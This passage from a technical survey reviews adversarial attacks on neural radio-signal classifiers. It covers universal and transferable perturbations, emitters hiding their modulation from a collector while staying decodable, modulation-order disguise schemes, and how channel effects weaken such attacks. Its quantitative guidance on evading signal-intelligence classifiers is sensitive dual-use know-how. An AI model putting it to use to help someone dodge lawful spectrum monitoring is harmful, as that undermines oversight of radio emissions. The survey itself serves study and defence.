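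Newer networks are still vulnerable to this. In *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026) trained a deeper network on six waveforms, including OFDM, with 1,024 samples per recording and little noise. The network classified every unaltered test signal correctly, but white-box PGD with $\epsilon = 0.1$ reduced its accuracy to about 33%, compared with 17% for random guessing. They give the attack's strength as a step size rather than a power ratio. If each sample had an average power of 1, the perturbation would have had at most 2% of the signal's power (an SPR of at least 17 dB).

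### One perturbation for many signals

Each of these perturbations is designed for a specific recording. A self-protecting emitter knows what it is about to send, but not where the collector will cut the transmission into recordings. If the collector starts 40 samples later than expected, every change appears 40 samples too early in the classifier's input.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on many different signals. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, call it a practical strategy because it doesn't depend on the data. An older method builds the pattern from a set of example signals, taken one at a time. For each example, it adds any further change needed to make the classifier choose a wrong label, and it reduces the pattern whenever it exceeds the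 power limit. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) applies this kind of method to classifiers that identify individual transmitters.

Sadeghi and Larsson found a much faster method. They take $N$ example signals and compute the gradient of the loss for each, scaled to length 1. They stack these gradients as the rows of a matrix $X$, and use a standard decomposition to find the direction that the rows have most in common:

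$$X = U \Sigma V^{T}, \qquad r = p \, v_1$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in the space of input values, ordered by how much of the gradients they account for, and $v_1$ is the first. The attack doesn't use $U$ or $\Sigma$. Scaling $v_1$ by $p$ gives the universal perturbation $r$. The decomposition doesn't determine whether to add or subtract $v_1$, but an attacker with a classifier to test on can try both. With 50 examples, the calculation took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the older loop, and the resulting perturbation caused more errors.

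A universal perturbation has to work on signals it wasn't designed for, so it needs more power to have the same effect. At an SPR of 10 dB, Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation halved the network's accuracy, while perturbations of the same power designed for individual signals left almost no correct labels. The universal perturbation was still far more damaging than Gaussian noise of equal power.

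The pattern was also nearly as effective when Sadeghi and Larsson shifted it circularly in time, moving the samples that ran off one end back to the other. If an emitter repeats a 128-sample pattern without a gap, any 128 consecutive samples are a circular shift of that pattern, so it makes little difference where the collector starts. A cover attack also needs to work at any time shift.

### When the collector's classifier is secret

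The calculations so far all use the gradient of the classifier under attack. Computing that gradient requires white-box access, including access to the processing that produces the network's input. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic justify studying only white-box attacks by pointing to the growing number of open-source models on public platforms. An emitter could download such a model, but it would have to learn that the collector uses it. The collector could also retrain a public model on its own recordings, which would change the parameters.

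An emitter without access to the collector's classifier can train its own, called a surrogate, and compute the perturbation on that. The attack transfers if the perturbation also makes the collector's classifier err. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which is about image classifiers, distinguishes this from a query-based attack, in which the attacker sends test inputs to the target classifier and uses its outputs to adjust the attack.

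Liu and colleagues tested natural evolution strategies (NES), a query-based attack that estimates the gradient by submitting randomly altered copies of a signal and comparing the classifier's outputs. They used 30 copies in each of 50 rounds, or roughly 1,500 test inputs for one signal. They report results only for defended classifiers. When a denoising network protected the modulation classifier, accuracy was 70% on unaltered signals and fell to between 66% and 43% under NES, depending on the attack's strength. A passive collector, however, would never return the outputs the attack needs.

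Transfer is possible because networks that learn the same task tend to become sensitive to similar changes. An attack transfers better the more closely their sensitivities match. Suppose the collector uses the simple classifier from earlier, and the emitter's surrogate has the right sign for 60% of the 256 weights. The correct 60% of the changes move the total in the intended direction and the other 40% move it back, so the shift is only a fifth of what a white-box attacker would get. The emitter would need 25 times the power, or 14 dB more, to make up the difference. Even without that increase, its perturbation would move the total about three times as far as random noise of the same power.

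Sadeghi and Larsson's black-box attack was much more successful than that. Their surrogate was a network without sliding filters, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They computed a universal perturbation on it, shifted the pattern randomly in time and applied it to the original classifier. It did about as much damage as a white-box universal perturbation, which suggests that an attacker needs neither access to the classifier nor synchronization.

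Flowers and colleagues point out that "black-box" in that study meant the attacker didn't know the network's structure or parameters but had its entire training dataset. The attacker's surrogate network also received the same 128 samples as the target, prepared in the same way. An emitter facing a real collector would also have to guess the training data, which samples the network receives, and how they are prepared.

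Krunz and colleagues describe decreasing levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker might know every design choice except the random starting values, in which case retraining the network still produces different parameters. It might know the layers but not how many filters each has, know only whether the network is convolutional or recurrent, or not know even the type of network. Separately, the attacker's training signals may differ from the defender's because they arrived over another channel. Krunz and colleagues conclude that the attacker's level of knowledge can profoundly affect the strength of the attack.

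Image attackers can often train on the same public pictures as their target. *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) points out that a wireless attacker has to collect its training signals over the air, so they carry the effects of its own channel. An emitter can still generate as many correctly labelled signals as it likes, because modulations have public definitions, but it can't easily reproduce how the collector's antenna, receiver and location affect those signals.

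Secret preprocessing is perhaps a bigger obstacle. If an emitter designs a repeating 128-sample pattern on a surrogate that takes 8 samples per symbol, but the collector resamples its recordings to 4 per symbol, the pattern will repeat every 64 samples and its changes will have a different shape from the ones the surrogate responded to. The collector may not use IQ samples as input at all. Huang and colleagues also list constellation diagrams, which plot I against Q, and cumulants among the usual inputs for recognising communication signals. The collector might also train its classifier on perturbed signals, which would change the classifier's gradients too.

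### How well perturbations transfer to newer networks

*Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) provides the recent evidence closest to the 2018 result. It used two surrogates to compute fast-gradient and PGD perturbations for 1,000 test signals from the RML family, then applied them to a transformer, a network that compares every part of the signal with every other part instead of sliding a filter along it. The paper reports that the perturbations transferred well. However, both surrogates were also transformers and differed mainly in their number of layers, so this doesn't show that an attacker can succeed after guessing the wrong type of network.

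Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, on radar signals, in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*. They trained nine networks to recognise ten types of simulated radar jamming: four convolutional networks, three recurrent or partly recurrent, and two based on transformers. Every network classified more than 98% of the unaltered test signals correctly. The attack used each network in turn as a surrogate against the other eight, which gives 72 pairs. The signals ranged from −1 to 1, and the attack could change each value by at most 0.05.

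A single FGSM step caused errors in 40% of cases on average. A well-known version that takes 20 steps, using momentum to smooth their direction, caused errors in only 44%, and it did worse than the single step with four of the nine surrogates. Repeated steps fit the perturbation more closely to the surrogate, and some of the weaknesses they exploit are specific to that network.

Xing and colleagues' own method counters this by varying the signal during the calculation. At each step it cuts the signal into three random segments, shifts each slightly in time, and either adds noise or rotates its phase. It then averages the gradient over ten such variations. Changes that help only with one exact version of the signal mostly cancel out, and the average success rate rises to 67%. The type of network still makes a large difference:

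| Surrogate | Target | Success with momentum (%) | Success with random variations (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Convolutional | Recurrent | 47.4 | 76.9 |
| Convolutional | Transformer | 20.3 | 52.7 |
| Recurrent | Convolutional | 44.3 | 60.1 |
| Recurrent | Transformer | 26.7 | 42.6 |
| Transformer | Convolutional | 45.8 | 66.5 |
| Transformer | Recurrent | 55.0 | 71.2 |

Attacks were hardest to transfer to transformers. Huang and colleagues list transformers among the main types of modern modulation classifier, so an emitter can't assume that the collector uses the convolutional design from the early experiments. An emitter with a transformer surrogate would have done reasonably well against the other two types. However, these percentages are for radar jamming signals rather than communications, so they may not carry over to modulation classifiers.

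Perturbations transferred much less well between networks in another radio task. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) studies networks that recognise people's activities from the way their bodies disturb a Wi-Fi signal. On one dataset, perturbations designed on a different network succeeded 0.1% of the time when their power was 40 dB below the signal's, and 14.5% of the time when it was 5 dB below. On another dataset, the rate rose from 0.2% to 22.1% over the same range. The results at 5 dB varied widely between pairs of networks. In a task that identifies people, perturbations designed to produce one particular wrong answer mostly failed to transfer, and on one dataset their success rate stayed near zero at every power.

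The surrogate and target had trained on the same data in that case also, so sharing training data doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer. The failure to make the target give a specific wrong answer matters most for an emitter that wants to pass for a licensed service.

An emitter can improve its chances by designing one perturbation against several surrogates. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) tested this on learned receivers, networks that decode a message rather than identify its modulation. A perturbation designed on one receiver also worked on four others with different structures. Adding surrogates improved the attack further, but going from 10 to 14 helped much less than earlier additions.

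The white-box finding from 2018 has therefore held up on newer networks and longer recordings. The black-box finding looks too optimistic as a general rule, since success rates now range from almost zero to about three quarters, depending on the task, the networks and the attack. None of these percentages shows how much a secret training set would reduce success, because the surrogates learned from the same data as their targets. Xing and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the format of the classifier's input. An emitter that has to guess both the training data and the input format would probably do worse, and before relying on the attack it would most need to know how much worse.

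## Can an emitter hide its modulation and still be understood by its own receiver?

The perturbation an emitter adds to hide its modulation acts like noise at its intended receiver. A stronger perturbation usually fools the collector more often but also causes more bit errors. How good a compromise the emitter can reach depends mostly on its modulation, and the modulations that carry the most data usually fare worst.

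### Seven percent of the energy

Hameed, György and Gündüz simulated this trade-off with eight modulations: BPSK, QPSK, 8-PSK (eight phases), 16-QAM, 64-QAM, PAM4 (four amplitude levels), and two smoothed kinds of frequency-shift keying, GFSK and CPFSK. The emitter protects its message with a rate-2/3 error-correcting code, so it sends three bits for every two message bits. The collector classifies blocks of 128 IQ samples, which hold 16 symbols each. Hameed and colleagues kept the blocks short because the collector still has to decode or jam the transmission after classifying it.

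They trained a separate convolutional network for each SNR between −20 and 20 dB. Without a perturbation, accuracy was close to 90% at high SNR and 40% at −10 dB, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

In their simplest scheme, the emitter runs PGD on the clean signal $x$ that it is about to send and ignores both noise and bit errors. It then scales the result so that its total power stays the same:

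$$\bar{x} = \alpha (x + \delta), \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\lVert x + \delta \rVert_2}$$

Here $n$ is 128, the energy of one block. Hameed and colleagues tried several limits and chose $\epsilon = 3$, which reduced the collector's accuracy a lot without causing too many bit errors. The perturbation's energy is then at most 9 out of 128, or 7%, and the SPR is $10 \log_{10}(128/9)$, or 11.5 dB.

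That 7% perturbation degrades the intended receiver's reception more than its size may suggest. Suppose the link has an SNR of 20 dB. After scaling, the message has about 93.4% of the transmitted power and the perturbation has 6.6%, while the channel noise adds 1%. If the perturbation acts like noise, the ratio of signal to everything else is 0.934/0.076, or about 11 dB. Transmitting at higher power barely helps, because the perturbation grows along with the signal, so the ratio cannot exceed 11.5 dB.

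At an SNR of 20 dB, the perturbation changed the network's accuracy as follows:

| Modulation | Accuracy without perturbation (%) | Accuracy with perturbation (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8-PSK | 98.6 | 1.7 |
| GFSK | 100 | 2.0 |
| QPSK | 99.6 | 7.0 |
| PAM4 | 100 | 9.6 |
| 16-QAM | 48.0 | 37.6 |
| 64-QAM | 52.6 | 37.6 |
| BPSK | 100 | 76.0 |
| CPFSK | 100 | 96.3 |
| Mean | 87 | 33 |

Accuracy varied widely between modulations. The network almost never recognised 8-PSK, GFSK, QPSK or PAM4, but it still recognised BPSK three times out of four and CPFSK nearly always. When Hameed and colleagues plotted the perturbed signals, CPFSK had kept its usual pattern of points, and BPSK still didn't look like any other modulation on the list. Random noise with the same energy as the perturbation barely changed the accuracy.

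An emitter had less to gain from perturbing 16-QAM and 64-QAM, because the network identified them correctly only about half the time even without a perturbation. It would do as well by recognising the QAM family and guessing between the two. These two modulations also had the most bit errors. In a test with the classifier trained at 10 dB, BPSK, QPSK, GFSK and CPFSK had no bit errors after decoding, even with $\epsilon$ as high as 6, which is four times the perturbation energy.

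The results for 8-PSK suggest that treating the perturbation as noise underestimates the bit errors at the emitter's own receiver. With random noise of the same energy, bit errors disappeared above 5 dB, but with the designed perturbations some remained until about 12 dB. This is probably because random noise spreads over the whole recorded band and the receiver's filter removes most of it, while more of a designed perturbation lies within the signal's band.

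Those accuracies assume white-box access. Hameed and colleagues also computed perturbations on a surrogate model, which they trained separately on noise-free signals. These perturbations did about as well as the white-box ones at medium SNR but fell behind quickly as the SNR rose. The emitter therefore loses some of its advantage at the SNRs where its perturbation should work best, even though this surrogate shared the target's design.

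### Counting bit errors while designing the perturbation

The simplest scheme limits the perturbation's size and hopes that the message survives. Hameed and colleagues' second scheme includes the bit error rate in the objective. The emitter looks for the signal $\bar{x}$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\big[\, L(\theta, \bar{x} + z_2, s) - \lambda\, e(\bar{x} + z_1, w) \,\big]$$

The first term is the classifier's loss for the true modulation $s$, with the collector's noise $z_2$. The second is the bit error rate $e$ for the message $w$, with the intended receiver's noise $z_1$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much bit errors count, and the expectation averages over the noise on both paths.

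PGD needs a gradient, and the bit error rate has none, because each bit is either right or wrong and a tiny change usually alters nothing. To estimate one, Hameed and colleagues moved every value of the signal up or down at random, counted the errors, made the opposite moves and counted again, then averaged the differences over 400 trials. This took so much computation that they processed 100 blocks together. A real emitter would have to hold back 1,600 symbols before sending any, a delay of one second at the paging signal's symbol rate.

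Their third scheme needs no weight. If $d$ is the direction in which the bit error rate rises fastest, scaled to length 1, the emitter removes that direction from each step:

$$\nabla_o L = \nabla L - \langle \nabla L, d \rangle\, d$$

The remaining step still raises the classifier's loss but, to a first approximation, doesn't change the bit error rate. For example, if the loss gradient is (3, 4) and bit errors rise only along the second axis, the emitter drops the second component and moves along (3, 0).

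Above about 12 dB, the second and third schemes fooled the classifier roughly as often as the simplest one. The third scheme, and the second with a large $\lambda$, also caused far fewer bit errors. With a large $\lambda$, a designed perturbation caused no more bit errors in 64-QAM than random noise of the same energy, but still significantly more than no perturbation.

A stronger error-correcting code can remove the remaining errors, but it lowers the data rate. With a rate-1/2 code, which sends two bits for every message bit, the second scheme produced no bit errors on 64-QAM at 16 dB or above. Each 64-QAM symbol carries six coded bits, so changing the code from rate 2/3 to rate 1/2 reduces the message bits per symbol from four to three. Hameed and colleagues describe the overall sacrifice in communication performance as minimal. This is fair for QPSK, but 64-QAM loses a quarter of its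 data rate, which is substantial.

### How much extra power the link needs

An emitter with transmit power to spare can also use it to keep its signal understandable to its own receiver while hiding its modulation. Flowers and colleagues measured how much extra power this requires in their self-protect test. They used FGSM without an error-correcting code and ran 10,000 trials at each SNR.

The reference case was an ordinary BPSK link at 10 dB. With a perturbation at an SPR of 8 dB, the emitter needed about 2 dB more power, or 1.6 times as much, to keep the same bit error rate. A collector with a clean recording then misclassified the signal nearly every time, but one receiving it at 10 dB still classified it correctly 20% of the time. Reducing that accuracy to nearly zero required an SPR of 4 dB and about 4 dB of extra power. For QPSK, 4 dB of extra power kept the bit error rate the same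 while the collector's accuracy fell below 20%.

These results are consistent with those of Hameed and colleagues. BPSK is hard to disguise with a perturbation that has 7% of the signal's energy, but its symbols are so far apart that it can tolerate a perturbation of 16% or even 40%. However, the extra power also makes the signal stronger at the collector, which should make the emitter easier to detect and locate.

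Modulations with closely spaced points can't avoid errors this way. At an SPR of 8 dB or below, 8-PSK had bit errors even without channel noise, so it would need an error-correcting code. Also without noise, 16-QAM had about 16% bit errors at an SPR of 4 dB and 25% at 0 dB. For comparison, the textbook formula gives about 19% for 16-QAM with Gaussian noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 dB per symbol.

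With perturbations this strong, the 16-QAM emitter would have done better not to attack, because at the same bit error rate the collector's accuracy was lower for an ordinary noisy signal than for a perturbed one. Flowers and colleagues suggest that if the collector already receives the signal poorly, the emitter should reduce its power or steer its beam instead. Weaker perturbations worked on 16-QAM, mainly when the collector had a clean recording, as it might if it were close to the emitter.

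An emitter needs much more perturbation power to pass for one particular modulation than to be mistaken for any wrong one. In a Virginia Tech master's thesis, *Enhancing Communications Aware Evasion Attacks on RFML Spectrum Sensing Systems*, DelVecchio (2020) tested an iterative version of FGSM on QPSK and a form of AM, with direct access to the classifier's input. For most target labels, the attack succeeded less than half the time until the SPR was about 0 dB, where the perturbation is as strong as the signal. A self-protecting emitter's own receiver would be unlikely to understand such a transmission.

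### Networks that learn the trade-off

An emitter can train a second neural network to produce the perturbed signal instead of computing new gradients for every block. Training takes a lot of computation, but each block then needs only one pass through the network. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley built an early network of this kind in 2019, and DelVecchio developed it further.

DelVecchio's generator has three convolutional layers. It takes in the IQ samples of the ordinary signal and outputs the samples to transmit. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

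$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha\,\big[-\log(1 - p_s)\big] + \beta\,\big[b \cdot \mathrm{EVM}\big] + \gamma\,\frac{E_p}{E_s}$$

The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1. In the first term, $p_s$ is the collector's confidence in the true modulation. With natural logarithms, the term is 2.3 when the confidence is 90% and 0.1 when it is 10%. The last term is the perturbation's energy divided by the signal's.

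The middle term protects the message. $b$ is the bit error rate after decoding, and EVM (error vector magnitude) is how far the perturbation moves the symbols. The bit error rate has no gradient, but EVM does, so the gradient of their product sets the direction and size of each adjustment to the signal during training. This avoids the hundreds of random trials that Hameed and colleagues needed.

DelVecchio tested whether the generator could learn to use an error-correcting code, mainly with QPSK and a Hamming code that turns every 4 bits into 7. A code makes any link more reliable once the SNR is high enough (about 9 dB in this case), so to isolate the effect of training, DelVecchio also sent coded signals through a generator trained without the code. The generator trained with it did roughly 25% better at communicating, which suggests that it had learned to put changes where the code could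 correct them.

For 8-PSK the improvement was about 6 dB, and the collector's accuracy never exceeded 10%. DelVecchio considered the attack on 8-PSK borderline impractical when training didn't include the code. A rate-1/2 convolutional code gave similar benefits on QPSK, so the effect isn't limited to Hamming codes.

The original generator had no information about the code's structure. In a further experiment, DelVecchio matched the width of one layer to a 12-bit code block, which fills 6 QPSK symbols, or 48 samples. Evasion improved by 5–10% compared with a code that didn't fit the layer. However, the redesigned generator caused more bit errors than the original, so this approach looks promising but not yet like a solution.

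The generator also worked against classifiers it hadn't trained on. With a light limit on perturbation power, the accuracy of three other networks stayed within about 1% of the original target's. With a tighter limit, the accuracy of the most different of the three was 3–4% higher. Even that network had only one extra layer and was trained on the same kinds of signal, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer.

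### Keeping the perturbation inside the band

The 2019 generator reduced its bit errors partly by putting much of its perturbation outside the signal's band. At 8 samples per symbol, the recording covers a band eight times as wide as the symbol rate, and the signal occupies only a small part of it. The intended receiver's filter removed the out-of-band part of the perturbation, while the classifier received all of it.

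This seems to avoid the trade-off, but the collector can easily counter it by filtering its recording before classification. The extra emissions might also reveal that something is wrong, or exceed the legal limit on emissions outside the transmitter's channel. Filtering would probably also weaken the perturbations of Hameed and colleagues and of Flowers and colleagues, because their methods don't limit the spectrum.

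DelVecchio's generator reduced the out-of-band part by about 20 dB, mostly because it had to produce the whole signal and was penalized for perturbation power. In the thesis, DelVecchio then tries two further remedies. One is to perturb the symbols before the transmitter's pulse-shaping filter, so that the perturbation is filtered along with the message. This left the spectrum nearly unchanged, and both evasion and bit errors were only slightly worse. The other, called spectral deception loss, adds a penalty to the training objective when the shape of the perturbed signal's spectrum differs from the original's.

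Perturbing symbols causes only a slight loss, which is encouraging for the emitter because it suggests that the out-of-band part of the perturbation wasn't essential. *Dual-Domain Constraints* considers how a perturbation changes both the waveform and the spectrum, since either change could reveal it.

### If the intended receiver knows

Everything above assumes an intended receiver with no information about the perturbation, such as older equipment that nobody can modify. A receiver that shares a secret with the emitter has more options.

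The simplest method is for the receiver to subtract the perturbation. This doesn't work when the emitter designs a new one for every block, because each perturbation depends on a message the receiver hasn't decoded yet. But if the emitter uses a universal perturbation, a receiver that knows the pattern, its timing and the channel can remove it, and the link loses only the power diverted from the signal. Assuming perfect subtraction, the calculated loss at an SPR of 11.5 dB is about 0.3 dB, compared with the drop from 20 to 11 dB worked out earlier. However, a repeating pattern would be hard to keep secret, because a collector could average many blocks until the data cancelled out and only the pattern remained.

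A receiver can also learn to filter out the perturbation. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) gives the intended receiver a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to turn perturbed signals back into clean ones. The receiver performed well at all perturbation strengths tested, but its task was classification, so the paper's results don't include a bit error rate. A collector that can generate similar perturbations could presumably train a similar filter.

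Wang and Wang (2026), in *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion*, propose transmitting a genuine signal of another modulation, using a rule that the intended receiver knows, instead of adding a perturbation. They argue that perturbations inevitably cause bit errors and do little against classifiers that use hand-designed features. The second point is doubtful, because Hameed and colleagues also attacked a decision tree built on such features, and it was usually less accurate than the neural network under the same attack.

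An emitter can disguise QPSK as 16-QAM by replacing each QPSK symbol with one of the four 16-QAM points in the same quadrant, chosen at random. Its receiver demodulates the signal as 16-QAM and recovers each QPSK symbol from the point's quadrant. If the emitter uses all four points equally often, the transmitted points have the same distribution as ordinary 16-QAM. In simulations, the accuracy of four neural networks at identifying the signal as QPSK fell to zero as the SNR rose. Because "16-QAM" correctly describes what the emitter sent, the disguise doesn't exploit a weakness in the networks, as an adversarial example usually does, and the emitter doesn't need to know anything about the collector's classifier.

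The disguise requires more power. At 10 dB per symbol, the textbook formulas give about 8 bit errors in 10,000 for ordinary QPSK and about 390 for the disguised version, because half the time each coordinate lies close to a quadrant boundary. The emitter needs a little over 6 dB more power to bring the errors back down to 8. This is more than the 4 dB that Flowers and colleagues found for QPSK, but their emitter needed white-box access and still didn't fool the collector every time.

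Wang and Wang let the emitter choose a partial disguise. They measure how far the transmitted points are from an even spread over the 16-QAM grid, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

$$D = \log_2 K - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

$M$ is the number of original symbols, $K$ is the number of points that can replace each one, and $H(p_m)$ is the entropy, or randomness, of the choice for symbol $m$. If the emitter always sends the same point for a given symbol, $D$ is 2 bits and the modulation is not disguised. Choosing among the points with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 reduces $D$ to about 0.15 bits, and equal probabilities reduce it to zero. The emitter minimises $D$ while keeping the bit error rate below a set limit.

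A bigger weakness is that the signal still carries the message. A collector that demodulates it as 16-QAM recovers both the quadrants and the random choices, and needs only the rule to separate them. Wang and Wang reply that the collector has no reason to suspect a rule and can't easily work it out, and that the emitter can change it. But grouping by quadrant is the most obvious rule to try. Scattering each group over the grid would hide the rule better, but neighbouring points would then belong to different groups, so more of the receiver's small errors would become bit errors.

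DelVecchio notes that older disguises of this kind could only imitate higher-order modulations. Wang and Wang also imitate lower-order ones, by putting information in how long a symbol lasts. To disguise 8-PSK, they sort its eight symbols into four pairs and give each pair one transmitted point. The emitter holds that point for one period to send one symbol of the pair and for two periods to send the other. A fifth point marks the boundary when two symbols from the same pair follow each other. Each symbol takes 1.5 periods on average, so the rate falls from 3 bits per period to 2.

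At high SNR, this scheme had fewer bit errors than ordinary 8-PSK. At low SNR it had more, because misjudging one duration can shift the symbols that follow. The five points form a spiral layout that wasn't among the ten modulations the classifiers knew, so they had to choose a wrong label. However, the unusual layout could draw an analyst's attention.

An emitter with several antennas can hide its modulation without any change to its receiver. In Wang and Wang's example, three antennas each send a simple four-point signal, and the three signals add up to 16-QAM at the intended receiver. One antenna might send 1 − j while the others send 2 and 2j, which add up to 3 + j. Wang and Wang simulated a collector that also had three antennas and could separate the signals, and three classical classifiers mostly failed to recognise the 16-QAM. But the emitter has to know the channel from each of its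 antennas to the receiver, because errors in its channel estimates would move the sum away from the intended point.

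## What is left of the change after the radio channel and an unsynchronised receiver?

The perturbation that reaches the collector differs from the one the emitter computed. The radio path weakens and distorts it, the collector's oscillator rotates its phase, and the collector starts recording at a moment the emitter can't choose. In simulations, these effects make a self-protect attack less successful. They reduce the success of a cover attack more, where the perturbation comes from a second transmitter and has to arrive with the right phase and timing relative to the emitter's signal.

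### The received signal

The equations given earlier used a single complex number for each path. A fuller model also needs echoes, frequency errors and timing errors. Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, treat each path as a set of echoes. Flowers and colleagues include a frequency offset, and Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, include a time lag between signal and perturbation. Combining the three gives the samples $r[k]$ that the collector records:

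$$\begin{aligned}\text{self-protect:}\quad r[k] &= e^{j2\pi\nu k}\sum_l h_l\,\big(x[k-l+\tau]+\delta[k-l+\tau]\big) + n[k]\\ \text{cover:}\quad r[k] &= e^{j2\pi\nu k}\sum_l h_l\,x[k-l+\tau] + e^{j2\pi\mu k}\sum_l g_l\,\delta[k-l+\tau'] + n[k]\end{aligned}$$

Here $k$ counts the samples in the recording. The strength and phase of the emitter's echo that arrives $l$ samples late are given by $h_l$, and $g_l$ does the same for the second transmitter. The frequency offset $\nu$ is expressed as a fraction of the sample rate, and the recording starts $\tau$ samples late. The second transmitter has its own oscillator and clock, so its perturbation has a separate frequency offset $\mu$ and time shift $\tau'$.

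Rotation and time shifts weaken a self-protect attack only because real networks respond somewhat differently to a rotated or shifted copy of the same recording. They would weaken a cover attack even if the classifier responded identically to every such copy, because they also move the perturbation relative to the signal.

### Noise, fading, echoes and filters

Noise leaves the perturbation unchanged but pushes the recording in a random direction, sometimes back towards the correct label. Flowers and colleagues took one BPSK recording with a perturbation at an SPR of 10 dB, which fooled the network, and added fresh noise 1,000 times at each of several levels. At an SNR of 17 dB, where the noise has a fifth of the perturbation's power, the network gave the correct label in about a quarter of the trials. At 13 dB, the correct label was ahead on average. The collector therefore did better with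 a noisier recording, although noise usually makes classification less accurate.

This doesn't hold for every signal. A QPSK recording stayed misclassified throughout, and the single 8-PSK and 16-QAM recordings didn't show the effect. In the larger self-protect test, noise weakened the attack on three of the four modulations.

Fading is a change in the strength and phase of the received signal as reflections add up or cancel. Engineers often use the Rayleigh model, which assumes many reflections and no dominant direct path. Under this model, the received power is less than a tenth of its average about 10% of the time. A self-protecting emitter's perturbation fades along with its signal, so the SPR stays the same, but both are weaker relative to the noise. In a cover attack, a fade on the second transmitter's path alone can raise the SPR at the collector from 10 dB to 20 dB.

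Multipath echoes also change the perturbation's shape if they arrive a sample or more apart. Suppose one echo arrives a sample late at half the amplitude. A perturbation that alternates between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ then arrives at half its original amplitude, because the echo of each value partly cancels the next value. A perturbation that stays at $+\epsilon$ for many samples arrives at one and a half times its original amplitude, because the echo adds to it.

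The collector's receive filter has a similar effect. The transmissions that Flowers and colleagues simulated use 8 samples per symbol and occupy about 17% of the recorded band. If a perturbation's power were spread evenly over that band, a filter that passed only the signal's frequencies would remove 83% of it and raise the SPR from 10 dB to almost 18 dB. A designed perturbation would probably lose less, since more of its power tends to lie near the signal's frequencies. Their simulated channel has no echoes and no such filter, so the simulation probably overstates how well the attack would work.

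### Small errors in time and frequency

Collectors often detect the start of a transmission by checking when the received energy crosses a threshold. Setting the threshold high enough to avoid false alarms makes the recording start late. The collector may also classify overlapping blocks, or skip blocks to save computation. Flowers and colleagues therefore say that the collector's blocks will almost certainly be misaligned with the emitter's to some degree.

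They measured its effect with FGSM perturbations on the RML2016.10A network, at SNRs of 10 and 20 dB, with 100 trials at each. At an SPR of 12 dB, starting the recording four samples (half a symbol) late raised the network's accuracy on perturbed signals by about 20 percentage points. Shifts of more than a full symbol weakened the attack little further, and accuracy on unperturbed signals barely changed.

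Frequency offsets arise because the collector has to estimate the signal's centre frequency. Flowers and colleagues tested their effect on the network they had trained on five modulations, because its training signals included offsets of up to 1% of the sample rate in either direction. The network's accuracy on ordinary signals held steady over that range. On perturbed signals, an offset of 0.1% raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points at both SNRs.

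An offset of 0.1% sounds negligible, but it turns the signal a little further with every sample:

$$360^\circ \times 0.001 \times 128 \approx 46^\circ$$

A frequency offset of 0.1% of the sample rate rotates the signal and perturbation by an eighth of a circle by the end of the recording. At a million samples a second, that offset is 1 kHz, or one part in a million of a 1 GHz carrier. Ordinary radio oscillators are often further off than that, so the collector has to estimate the correction from the signal itself, and the estimate is rarely exact.

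These losses are substantial, but an attacker can plan for them. The attacker can use a repeating universal pattern, which tolerates time shifts but needs more power, or average the gradient over many possible errors, much as Xing and colleagues did with radar jamming signals. They were trying to improve transfer between networks, so their success rates don't measure how well the method works against a badly synchronised collector.

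### Phase decides whether a cover attack works

For a small perturbation, the change in the classifier's loss is roughly linear. Suppose the second transmitter has designed $\delta$ to point along the gradient, but it arrives with a phase error $a$ relative to the intended phase. The loss then changes by about

$$\Delta L \approx |g|\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2\,\cos a$$

Only the cosine depends on the phase error. At 60 degrees the perturbation has half its intended effect, and at 90 degrees it has none. Beyond 90 degrees it lowers the loss, which helps the collector. The table converts the phase errors into path-length errors for a 1 GHz signal, which has a wavelength of 30 centimetres:

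| Phase error | Intended effect that remains | Error in path length at 1 GHz |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° | 100% | 0 cm |
| 30° | 87% | 2.5 cm |
| 60° | 50% | 5 cm |
| 90° | 0% | 7.5 cm |
| 180° | −100% | 15 cm |

A transmitter that doesn't know the phase at all gets at least half the intended effect a third of the time, and an effect in the wrong direction half the time. Large perturbations follow the linear formula less closely, and a network may misclassify a signal for reasons that the formula leaves out. But a cover transmitter would need to know the path length to within a few centimetres to be confident of its effect.

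The attacker would also need to keep its oscillator in step with the emitter's. If their frequencies differ by 0.1% of the sample rate and they start in phase, the perturbation keeps about 90% of its effect over the first 128-sample recording, assuming the gradient is equally strong throughout. After 256 samples the oscillators are 92 degrees apart, so the third recording starts with the perturbation working slightly against the attacker. With a difference of 1%, the perturbation keeps only about 12% of its effect over the first recording.

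Slow signals tolerate larger timing errors. At a million samples a second, a four-sample error corresponds to a path difference of 1.2 kilometres. For the paging signal described earlier, at 8 samples per symbol, the same four-sample error corresponds to 94 kilometres, so differences in distance would hardly matter.

### Designing the perturbation for the channel

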